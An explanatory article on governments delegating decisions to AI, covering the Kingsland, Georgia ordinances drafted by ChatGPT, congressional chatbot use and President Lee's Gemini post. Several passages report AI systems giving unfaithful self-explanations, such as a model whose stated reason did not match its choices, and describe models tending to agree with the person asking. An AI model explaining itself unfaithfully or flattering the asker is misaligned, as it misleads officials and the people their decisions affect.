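# Delegating government decisions to AI systems

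## What does it mean to delegate a government decision to an AI system?

Delegating a government decision to an AI system means letting the system's output largely settle that decision. The decision may concern one person, such as whether a tenant gets help with the rent, or a whole country, such as what a law should say. The delegation is formal if a statute, decree or agency rule openly provides for the system's role. Often no rule does, and an official types a question into a chatbot (a general-purpose conversational AI system built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) and uses the answer, perhaps without telling anyone. This is informal reliance, and it becomes delegation when the answer largely settles the decision.

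Governments automated decisions long before chatbots existed. Weitzenboeck's *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (2021) reports that Norway's housing benefit system became the country's first fully automated routine in the early 1970s. By 2021, computers in Norway decided most housing benefit applications, most individual tax assessments and more than 70 percent of applications to the state student loan fund with no official involved. AI has since spread well beyond benefits offices. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, describes judges who consult chatbots on the meaning of words in a statute and a parliament that uses an AI model to deal with amendments.

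### Five degrees of delegation

Røhl (2023), in *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration*, describes the automation of administrative decisions as a continuum. At one end, a system gathers data and presents them to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision, and at the far end it decides with no official involved. To place current systems, it helps to add a point for those that also write text, such as chatbots, and another, between suggestion and full automation, for those whose decisions need an official's approval.

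1. The AI informs. It collects the tenant's wages from the tax register and the rent from the lease, and a caseworker works out whether the tenant qualifies.
2. The AI drafts. The caseworker decides to grant the benefit, and the system writes the letter, including the reasons.
3. The AI recommends. It proposes a refusal, because the lodger's payments push the household's income over the limit. The caseworker reads the file, weighs the proposal against everything else in it, and decides.
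4. The AI decides subject to sign-off. It produces a finished refusal, which takes effect once the caseworker approves it.
5. The AI decides alone. The tenant receives a refusal in a case that no official has seen.

A caseworker who receives a recommendation still has to make a decision, but one who receives a finished refusal only has to look for a reason to stop it, and may be able to approve it with a single click. Caseworkers may not control the outcome even at the low end of the scale, where the system only provides information, because it can determine the outcome by leaving out a document that would have changed it.

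Full automation is routine in some welfare offices. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, says it decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions "without a person having been involved". Its software checks the application against the legal criteria, sets the benefit period and produces the notice. Some refusals go out automatically, while other problem cases go to a caseworker. Applicants can ask for a caseworker's assessment, demand an explanation and appeal.

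A decision process has a human in the loop if a person must approve the AI system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer overrides the system by rejecting or changing its output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and it is the main reason to question whether reviewers who can override a system would do so.

### When the signature and the decision come apart

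Agencies have a legal reason to put a human name on a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the official guidelines, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave, whom Weitzenboeck cites, also consider a decision solely automated if it formally belongs to a person who never actively assessed it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in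 the SCHUFA case that producing a score about somebody is itself an automated decision if another organisation bases its own decision decisively on that score.

A caseworker who signs every refusal without opening the files has in fact delegated the decision, whatever the agency's rules call it. A high approval rate does not prove delegation by itself. Someone who reads each file and agrees every time because the system is accurate has still decided. The reviewer's working conditions are better evidence. The AEPD looks at whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to judge it, independence from pressure, and enough information and time. As an example of too little time, it describes a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day.

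Informal reliance on AI hides the real degree of delegation more thoroughly, because there is no label to compare with the facts. If a caseworker privately pastes the tenant's file into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the agency's records will show that a human made the decision.

### What fixed rules, scores and chatbots can explain

The tenant who gets a refusal will want to know why, and in most democracies the agency must explain. Norwegian law requires the explanation to cover the rules applied, the facts and, where the agency had a choice, the main considerations behind that choice. How well an automated decision can meet this duty depends on the technology. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that research on government often treats "AI" as one thing and so applies findings about one technology to another.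 Their typology has more categories, but the main differences in how decisions can be explained are between fixed-rule software, statistical scoring and chatbots.

In fixed-rule software, programmers write the decision rules out in code. The program can therefore report exactly why it refused a claim, for instance that income exceeded the limit by a certain amount, and the same facts produce the same result each time. That result can still be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues mention benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy distortions in the software. Thousands of interacting rules can also become too complex for anyone to follow, and a rule that looks neutral may put one group at a disadvantage. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work could disadvantage women on maternity leave.

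Statistical scoring derives its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, uses logistic regression, a method that gives each factor a weight auditors can read. Even experts cannot read deep neural networks and other complex models this way, so they have to test the system's behaviour from outside and rely on approximate explanations after the fact. Even a fully readable score is a poor reason to give a particular person, because it shows that a case resembles earlier cases, not that this tenant misreported the lodger. Britain's welfare department used an algorithm of this kind to pick housing benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. After three years of real use, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm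 mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the department had reviewed the claims of some 200,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

A chatbot will give a fluent explanation of any answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful", on the grounds that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs. The paper also notes that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical input. The tenant could therefore be approved on one run and refused on the next.

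Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put the matter to a test. If a chatbot refuses one tenant and gives high savings as the reason, an observer who believes the explanation should be able to predict what it will do with a similar tenant who has no savings. The researchers ran this kind of check on 18 models, with 7,000 pairs of related cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five other models predicted each answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

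gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations corrected 11 to 37 percent of the wrong predictions. Models also explained their own answers better than other models did, including stronger ones, which is evidence against the claim that they have no access to their own workings. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors, and the rate was about 7 percent for the most advanced models tested. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than steer a car into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to steer into the men. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may have changed.

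An agency may not always need to know what went on inside the model. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that a chatbot's text can contain reasons that people can test without understanding how the model works. If the letter gives an income limit and a wage, an appeals officer can compare them with the regulation and the payslip. This check catches plain errors of law, such as when New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It works much less well when the stated reason is that the tenant's rent was "not reasonable", because there is no figure to compare and a different, unstated reason could have determined the decision.

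### Agents and the point of review

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to other software, that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent, so that it can query public databases by itself to handle complicated requests.

An agent given the tenant's application might look up the wages, write to the landlord, count the lodger as a member of the household, calculate the income, draft the refusal and close the case. The important step is counting the lodger, but a caseworker who sees only the finished letter sees a correct calculation for a household of three. With an ordinary chatbot, a person can review each output before using it. An agent's early choices shape its later ones and may have had effects, such as the letter to the landlord, before anyone reviews them. Rystrøm and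 colleagues write that "the oversight point has moved". Somebody has to decide beforehand which steps need approval, watch the agent while it runs and be able to stop it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. When the user is an approver, the agent asks for help only after a failure, at a high-risk point or where approval is required. A caseworker in this role would see the lodger question only if someone had thought to class it as high-risk. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" among the role's open problems. An observer gets activity logs and an emergency off switch.

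### Cases, rules and choices between values

The tenant's application requires an individual decision, which settles what the law means for a particular person or firm. That decision applies a general rule, the regulation that sets the income limit for everyone. The regulation rests on political choices, such as whether public money should go to tenants or to building more homes, and how far to favour families with children over single pensioners. An appeals body can check the individual decision against the regulation, and analysts can test whether the regulation achieves its aim. Evidence cannot settle the political choices, because people who agree on all the facts may still rank the aims differently.

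In practice, automation blurs these distinctions. A programmer who codes "household" to include lodgers has in effect made a general rule, though the task looked technical. Whoever sets the score at which a claim goes to review has made a value judgment about how many innocent people the agency may bother for each wrong payment it finds.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between several lawful decisions. ACA-Europe's *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, describes a choice between consequences that are "all legal". Statutes usually grant discretion with the word "may", as in a rule that the agency may waive the income limit in cases of hardship. Interpretation differs from discretion because the official is not free to choose either answer. For example, to decide whether a lodger belongs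 to the household, the caseworker has to determine what "household" means.

Both have been hard to automate because fixed-rule software needs every relevant factor spelled out in advance, and someone can nearly always bring up a new factor when the rule uses a word such as "reasonable" or "suitable". Nine of the Norwegian statutes and regulations that Weitzenboeck examined therefore bar fully automated decisions on such terms unless the outcome is "indubitable", which she notes is itself hard to automate. One workaround is to have a caseworker enter yes or no for "reasonable" and let the software do the rest. Chatbots remove this practical obstacle because they will answer whether a rent is reasonable even if nobody has listed the factors. Any case for leaving the question to a person now has to rest on law or principle.

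### Accountability

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may face consequences as a result, ranging from fines to a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, even if nobody imposes them. Openness alone does not meet this definition. If an agency publishes the code of its benefits software, critics can read it, but the agency does not yet have to answer to any particular forum.

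If the caseworker decided the tenant's case, an appeals body can ask why the lodger counted and get an answer. If the caseworker signed a finished refusal without reading it, the appeals body can still hold a hearing and the caseworker can even face discipline, but the only explanation available is the system's own output. An accountability gap exists when a decision does harm and nobody can be made to explain it or bear the consequences. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that such gaps come from how people design the technology and the institution around it, and are not an unavoidable effect of AI. In their view, someone can be answerable even for a fully automated refusal, provided that the agency keeps a clear line from the system to a responsible human and that the staff who work with the system can check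 that it functions correctly.

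## How do lawmakers and leaders use chatbots now?

Lawmakers and leaders use chatbots to look up facts, write speeches and letters, prepare questions for hearings and draft laws. Much of this reliance is informal and leaves few official records. In a few cases, reporters have obtained chat logs, or someone has left a chatbot's words in a public document by mistake. Otherwise, the public knows only what officials and their staff choose to say, often anonymously.

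The polling company Gallup found that the share of US government workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 40 percent in 2025. These figures cover public employees in general, few of whom write laws, and don't distinguish between correcting the tone of an email and drafting an ordinance.

### How a reporter obtained the Kingsland logs

The most detailed record comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. Lee Spell has been its city manager since 2014, running the administration under the elected mayor and council.

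In the autumn of 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for transcripts of chatbot sessions that had helped produce laws. Hsieh described the results in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some governments refused, citing legal privileges. Many were still searching when the article came out in November, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell exported his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or nearly two a day.

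Only one complete export came from more than 120 governments, which is a poor basis for judging typical use. An official who hands over everything may use chatbots more than his peers, or may just be less worried about disclosure. Spell also had a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers, so the drafts in his logs may be worse than those other officials were getting at the time.

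### The data centre ordinance

Late in 2025, Spell began hearing talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no building standards for data centres. He wanted rules on energy, water and the environment in place before one was built. On 23 December he gave ChatGPT a set of regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and told it to "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". It produced a draft in under a minute. According to Hsieh, ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

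Spell submitted the ordinance, and the council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member said they didn't know who had put it together but called it "really good work". Nobody had told the council that an AI system wrote it, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's investigation. The city has no documented policy on AI use.

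The ordinance dealt with matters on which residents and landowners have opposed interests. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists its main provisions. Major data centres could go only in light or heavy industrial zones, and only with a special permit. They had to be 500 feet from residential zones, or 300 feet in some cases. They also needed closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of drawing more, and had to meet separate noise limits for day and night. The 500-foot distance is a political choice, because it makes some plots worthless to a developer and leaves some families living next to a data centre. Officials in DeKalb may have chosen some of these figures, since ChatGPT was working from their proposal.

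Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes in its account of the logs that the text also referred to a heavy industrial district, which Kingsland's zoning code does not have. Rules borrowed from another county are prone to this kind of mistake, whoever rewrites them, because each place draws up its own zones. Another clause let the city manager, Spell's own post, waive the cooling requirement.

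### The missing hearing

Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, but Kingsland voted without holding one. Eleven days later a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group, and learned that the city had not held the hearing. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

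That prompt got most of the publicity, but it is weak evidence of delegation, because Spell had already decided what to tell Floore and wanted help with the tone. ChatGPT also didn't cause the omission, since arranging hearings is the city's job. Still, the way the ordinance was drafted may have made the mistake easier to make, because a lawyer asked to draft zoning rules might well have raised the question of a hearing. Kingsland has a small staff, and Spell often does the work of an in-house lawyer himself.

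On 1 May the commander of the nearby Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay, Captain William Dull, asked the mayor to postpone any action on Tovey's request, citing the area's water supply and power grid. Tovey withdrew the request three days later, hours before the planning board was due to consider it, according to the local news site The Current GA (2026). The city then published a notice questioning whether further procedural steps "could have or should have been taken". In the notice, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed that the council, at its meeting on 11 May, suspend the ordinance for 90 days and stop processing data centre applications in the meantime. The Current GA reported that Spell recommended a moratorium. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing,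 2026).

The people who forced this reversal objected to the missing hearing and the data centre. They did not need to know that a chatbot had written the text, a fact Hsieh disclosed only in November. Public scrutiny can therefore correct a bad AI-drafted law like any other bad law, if enough people care about the subject.

### Water fees and staff policies

Kingsland's ordinance on backflow, the movement of contaminated water back into the public supply, came out of a similar exchange, but ChatGPT had more influence in this one. It offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell replied "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged.

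The package included an annual registration fee of $25. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that it should have been a one-time charge, and did not recognise another fee. The sums are small, but a customer registered for ten years would pay $250 instead of $25.

Other texts went through even faster. Spell asked for a policy under Title VI, the part of the US Civil Rights Act that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The city passed the result four days later, changing only the contact details. ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to produce a policy under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act. Some texts went onto the council's agenda after sessions as short as three minutes.

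### Spell's defence

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, but that the city will use ChatGPT's output unedited if it meets the city's needs. He also maintains that the data centre ordinance may not have needed a hearing. He said he uses the tool so much because it takes over grunt work and lets him spend more time in the field on construction projects.

This defence is partly sound. Neither the lack of edits nor the three-minute session proves that nobody read the policy. A policy that restates federal law may need no changes beyond a phone number, and the log covers only the time spent with the chatbot, so Spell could have studied the draft for an hour afterwards.

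The errors are harder to excuse, because the city's own code and staff could have exposed both, and whatever review took place missed them. Anyone who compared the data centre draft with Kingsland's zoning code would have found that one of the two districts did not exist. The superintendent spotted the problem with the fee, but evidently only after the city had adopted it.

People in Kingsland made the broad decisions. Spell chose the subjects, supplied the DeKalb text and could have rejected any draft, and the council could have voted no. But ChatGPT's draft largely determined the details of the water package that became law, such as what residents would pay and how often, which counts as delegation by the definition used here. The delegation was informal and undisclosed, so the council members who voted on the fees had no particular reason to check where the numbers came from.

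### Other cities and states

Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle sent its records in instalments. Most of the chats were mundane, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarise meeting notes and soften the tone of emails. One Everett employee asked for a letter in "the Mayor's voice" that would sound more collaborative and less aggressive.

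The contrast with Kingsland comes partly from what the reporters asked for. Hsieh asked for sessions that had helped to make laws, while the broadcasters asked for everything. The Washington logs are therefore the better guide to how city employees use chatbots, and Kingsland shows how much one senior official can rely on them. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a professor at the University at Albany who studies AI in local government, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context".

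Some politicians are open about using chatbots. Aides to Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, California, ask ChatGPT to help draft talking points before ribbon-cuttings, according to O'Brien's *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* (2025). In September 2026, two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued over agenda items that one commissioner said AI tools had drafted in full or in part, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

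Lawmakers have been disclosing AI-written legislation since 2023, though they usually choose when to do so. In October of that year, the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance that stops the water department from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. Councilman Ramiro Rosário had described the idea to ChatGPT in about 250 characters and received the bill about 15 seconds later, the South China Morning Post reported. He revealed this only in late November, after the ordinance had become law, according to AP's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023). The policy was Rosário's own, since his prompt already stated who should not pay and in what circumstances, and ChatGPT put it into legal form.

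Two American state legislators reported similar experiments. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, introduced a tenants' rights bill in 2023 and said that AI had drafted it. Alexander Kolodin, a member of the Arizona House of Representatives, said that ChatGPT had written the central definition in a 2024 state law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Because a definition determines what a law covers, Kolodin used ChatGPT for more than polishing the wording, but he knew what he was asking for and could judge the answer. It is less clear that anyone in Kingsland had a view on the water fees before ChatGPT proposed them.

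### AI-drafted bills in the US Congress

In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, accidentally produced the clearest documentary evidence of chatbot use in Congress. It filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had copied the chatbot's answer into the public record without removing the label.

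Luna was unembarrassed and wrote that "most staff use it." She also said that she had not used AI to write the amendment itself and had told her staff to double-check. The record proves only that somebody used Claude for the summary. Luna's word is the only evidence that people wrote the amendment and that most staff use chatbots. Even a summary can matter, because members had filed hundreds of amendments to the bill and a busy colleague may read nothing else.

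House bills usually go through the Office of Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-drafted bills were straining the office, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with it. One person who had advised it on AI said the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to write the same bill from scratch. Four House staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine.

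The office was busy before chatbots arrived. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* combines Politico's reporting with March 2026 testimony by the head of the office, Warren Burke. In the 2023–2024 Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than in the 2015–2016 Congress. In 2025 it had 78 attorneys, 59 percent more than in the 2019–2020 Congress. Their average experience had fallen by 22 percent over the same period, and 58 percent had served for less than ten years.

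Whether AI has increased the number of requests is much less certain. Politico cited a rise of 72 percent, from 3,271 requests in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the current one, which began in January 2025. Over the first 13 months, however, requests rose only 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Excluding the first 60 days, members sent the office about 6 percent fewer requests than in the previous Congress (17,616, down from 18,708).

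These counts are inconclusive because a one-line idea and a 40-page chatbot draft each count as one request. Burke testified that text from outside the office, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. The 13-month period also ended in early 2026, and staff may have adopted chatbots faster since then. Burke described the problem as a future one, writing that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". The claim that repairing drafts already takes longer than writing new ones comes from one anonymous adviser, and no published measurement supports or contradicts it.

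### What goes wrong in the drafts

People describe small drafting errors that have large effects. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a person's tax bill. A $1,000 deduction only lowers the person's taxable income, so at a tax rate of 22 percent it is worth $220. A grant can also reach people who owe no tax. If a member asks a chatbot for "$1,000 of help for families", which families get the help depends on the form the chatbot picks, and the member may not notice that it made a choice.

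Definitions can also contain errors that are easy to miss. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Bills can also cite existing statutes incorrectly. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called these incorrect references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

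Human drafters make all of these mistakes too, and nobody has published an error rate for human or AI drafting. It is also unclear from the interviews which models the staff had used, which matters because models improve within months. Still, the examples show that an AI-drafted bill can contain policy choices that look like mere choices of wording.

The office has its own automated tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing federal law. It returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. The office has also set up a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft's chatbot Copilot for tasks such as legal research. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the comparison tool, pointed out that members and interest groups may write bills with commercial AI, while the lawyers who check those bills currently cannot use it.

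Politico found that no bill voted on by either chamber was entirely AI-written. This is only partly reassuring, because staff have little reason to disclose their use of AI, and one told Politico that using it still feels taboo. The finding also doesn't cover any bill that AI wrote only in part. Kingsland's data centre ordinance, for example, would not count as entirely AI-written, because ChatGPT wrote most but not all of it, starting from DeKalb County's proposal.

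### What congressional staff say they do

For a 2026 article, Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and obtained both chambers' internal AI policies. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Many of the uses the reporters heard about are clerical. Sydney Broome, press secretary to the Louisiana Democrat Cleo Fields, saves three or four hours a week by asking Claude for lists of local reporters, but she will not use it to write anything in Fields's name. Another aide put years of text messages into a personal Claude account, which he now uses to look up which reporter accepted which story.

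A few uses come closer to public decisions. One Republican aide said he uses Copilot to write appropriations amendments, which change how the government spends money. His subcommittee had also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. The choice of witnesses strongly affects which arguments a committee hears, and a member reading out the questions may not know that AI helped write them. In South Dakota, where state senators have no full-time staff, the Republican senator Amber Hulse said she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, speeches and writing legislation.

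Members of Congress say they mostly use chatbots to look things up. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, talks to ChatGPT on long drives about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. He compared it to talking to an expert, but added that "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct". While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts uses chatbots to look up demographic information.

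Both chambers of Congress have approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff now use roughly half of them. People familiar with the House's operations said one motive for the purchase was to keep up with the Trump administration, which has been pushing AI throughout the executive branch. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, which gives staff with partisan work a reason to use other chatbots.

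House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' personal information, to create deepfakes, or to use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Staff may therefore use a chatbot to help write a bill, as long as a person finalises it. Penalties range from losing access to the tools to dismissal, fines and prison. Nobody the reporters asked could name a case of formal discipline, and most staff said they did not know the rules. A former senior Republican staffer described his office as "a free-for-all". Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan bars her staff from using AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office does unannounced spot checks.

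### Heads of government

Evidence about national leaders is even thinner, and most of it comes from the leaders themselves. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. He said he used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said no security-sensitive information went into the tools.

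Kristersson's habit is harder to trace than Spell's. When a chatbot drafts an ordinance, anyone with the chat log can compare its text with the law. A leader who asks for a second opinion is still making up his mind, and the chatbot's answer may leave no words in any document. Asking could be harmless, or even useful, if the leader treats the answer as one view among several. Kristersson described the practice only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether he does.

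The best-known case involving President Donald Trump is a suspicion that his administration used a chatbot to devise a tariff formula. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on most countries. For many of them, it set the rate by dividing the US trade deficit with the country by US imports from it, then halving the result. People soon found that several chatbots suggested much the same method when asked for a simple way to even out trade deficits. The resemblance does not show that anyone in the White House consulted a chatbot, because the formula is simple enough for a person to think of, and chatbots learn from what people have written.

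### Did a chatbot change the decision?

Telling whether a chatbot changed a decision requires knowing what the official would have decided without it, and even the Kingsland logs rarely show this. Spell wanted data centre rules before he opened ChatGPT, and he already had DeKalb's proposal. He might have adapted it by hand and reached the same distances and noise limits. The backflow package is stronger evidence that ChatGPT changed a decision, because it suggested a fee resolution and Spell agreed in one word, but the water department might have asked for fees anyway.

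Chatbots' influence is harder to trace in Congress. If Flood's chatbot had told him that private equity firms bought few homes, he might have dropped part of the housing bill, or he might have looked for a better source. Advice against acting is the hardest to detect, because it can result in no bill being written. A senator who asks a chatbot about Medicaid in the car may vote on it months later without remembering where a fact came from.

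The available cases are also a skewed sample. Staff who find AI use embarrassing keep quiet about it, so actual use is probably higher than reported. Reporters who obtain logs pick out the striking sessions, which can make ordinary use look more consequential than it is. More logs would help with both problems, but they don't record what an official thought before asking the chatbot. Measuring the chatbot's influence would require that record, and none of these governments is known to keep one.

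## How could a chatbot's advice change votes and policy?

A chatbot's advice can affect a public decision in several ways. Its answer depends partly on how the official words the question, and models tend to agree with the person asking. When a chatbot writes a first draft, the draft contains choices that later readers may leave unchanged. Models can also be politically biased, sometimes because their developers want them to be. Because many officials consult the same few models, one error can affect many votes.

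Without records of what officials thought before they consulted a chatbot, much of the evidence has to come from experiments on members of the public. More unusual evidence came from a political row in South Korea in October 2026, when politicians from opposing parties, and then journalists, asked the same chatbot about the same dispute and published its answers.

### "I asked Gemini"

South Korea abolished its Prosecutors' Office on 2 October 2026 and set up the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Public Prosecution Office. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both at Cabinet meetings. Earlier governments had kept investigators and prosecutors out of these meetings to protect their neutrality. No prosecutor general attended in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs attended only three times, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), which draws on the Korean daily Chosun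 Ilbo. Lee broke with the custom in December 2025, when he told the agencies under each ministry to attend.

The row began after Kim Ji-yong, the investigation agency's first chief, attended the Cabinet meeting of 20 October. The opposition objected that his agency might one day have to investigate the president, the ruling party or government officials, as Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. Lee's own trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office.

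The next day Lee posted the chatbot's answer on X under the title "I asked Gemini". It called the demand to exclude the two chiefs "a sophistry", as translated in Son's *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (2026), and argued that blocking them would put their agencies "outside of democratic control". NewsTomato's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) lists the provisions in the post. Article 66 of the Constitution gives executive power to the government under the president. Article 11 of the Government Organization Act lets the president direct and supervise the heads of central agencies. Article 12 lets the heads of important agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak about their own work if the prime minister designates them.

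Lee added in a separate post that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard services already attended, and that the real anomaly was treating investigators differently. He promised not to direct individual investigations.

Members of the People Power Party, the main opposition, then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and reported that Gemini said it could create that perception. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked instead about Lee's trials. According to Jang, Gemini answered, "Of course they should resume".

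On 22 October Lee said he had quoted Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic logic and facts, not because he needed an answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that Lee "was not asking AI about how to govern" and had only checked facts about the law. Sung also pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at the 13 October Cabinet meeting, as 박 (2026) reported in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*.

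### Permission and good judgement

Lee had opened Cabinet meetings to these agencies ten months before the post and had publicly defended the practice a week before it. Nothing in the record suggests that Gemini changed his mind, so he was using the chatbot to support a position he already held, not delegating the decision to it.

The claim that he only checked legal facts is harder to accept in full. The provisions he cited do allow the two chiefs to attend. But a rule that lets the prime minister designate agency heads also appears to let the prime minister leave some out. Inviting them is therefore discretionary, and critics mainly complained that Lee had used his discretion badly. According to 观察者网, a civic group usually friendly to the ruling party argued that the president's power to supervise the agencies does not justify seating their heads in the Cabinet room. Gemini responded as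 if this disagreement about judgement were a mistake about the law.

Lim (2026), in the Korea Herald column *Stop saying these things about AI*, similarly criticizes South Korea's head of state for citing a chatbot to defend a government decision. Lim argues that the country has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars, and that either could have given an opinion and defended it. Lim knows of no earlier head of state who cited a chatbot for this purpose.

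### How the question shapes the answer

The published answers seem to contradict one another because the politicians asked different questions. Lee reportedly asked whether the two chiefs could attend. Kim Jae-won asked whether their attendance could damage confidence. The Chosun Ilbo asked whether the practice was right, and Gemini replied that it was uncommon and that such officials were not, in principle, among those who attend. All three answers could be true, since a practice can be lawful, unusual and bad for public trust.

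An official can therefore get a useful quotation from a model that says nothing false, by asking only about the consideration that favours the official's own side. The same happens with human advisers, but a ministry lawyer who knows the controversy would probably point out that the minister had asked about only one side.

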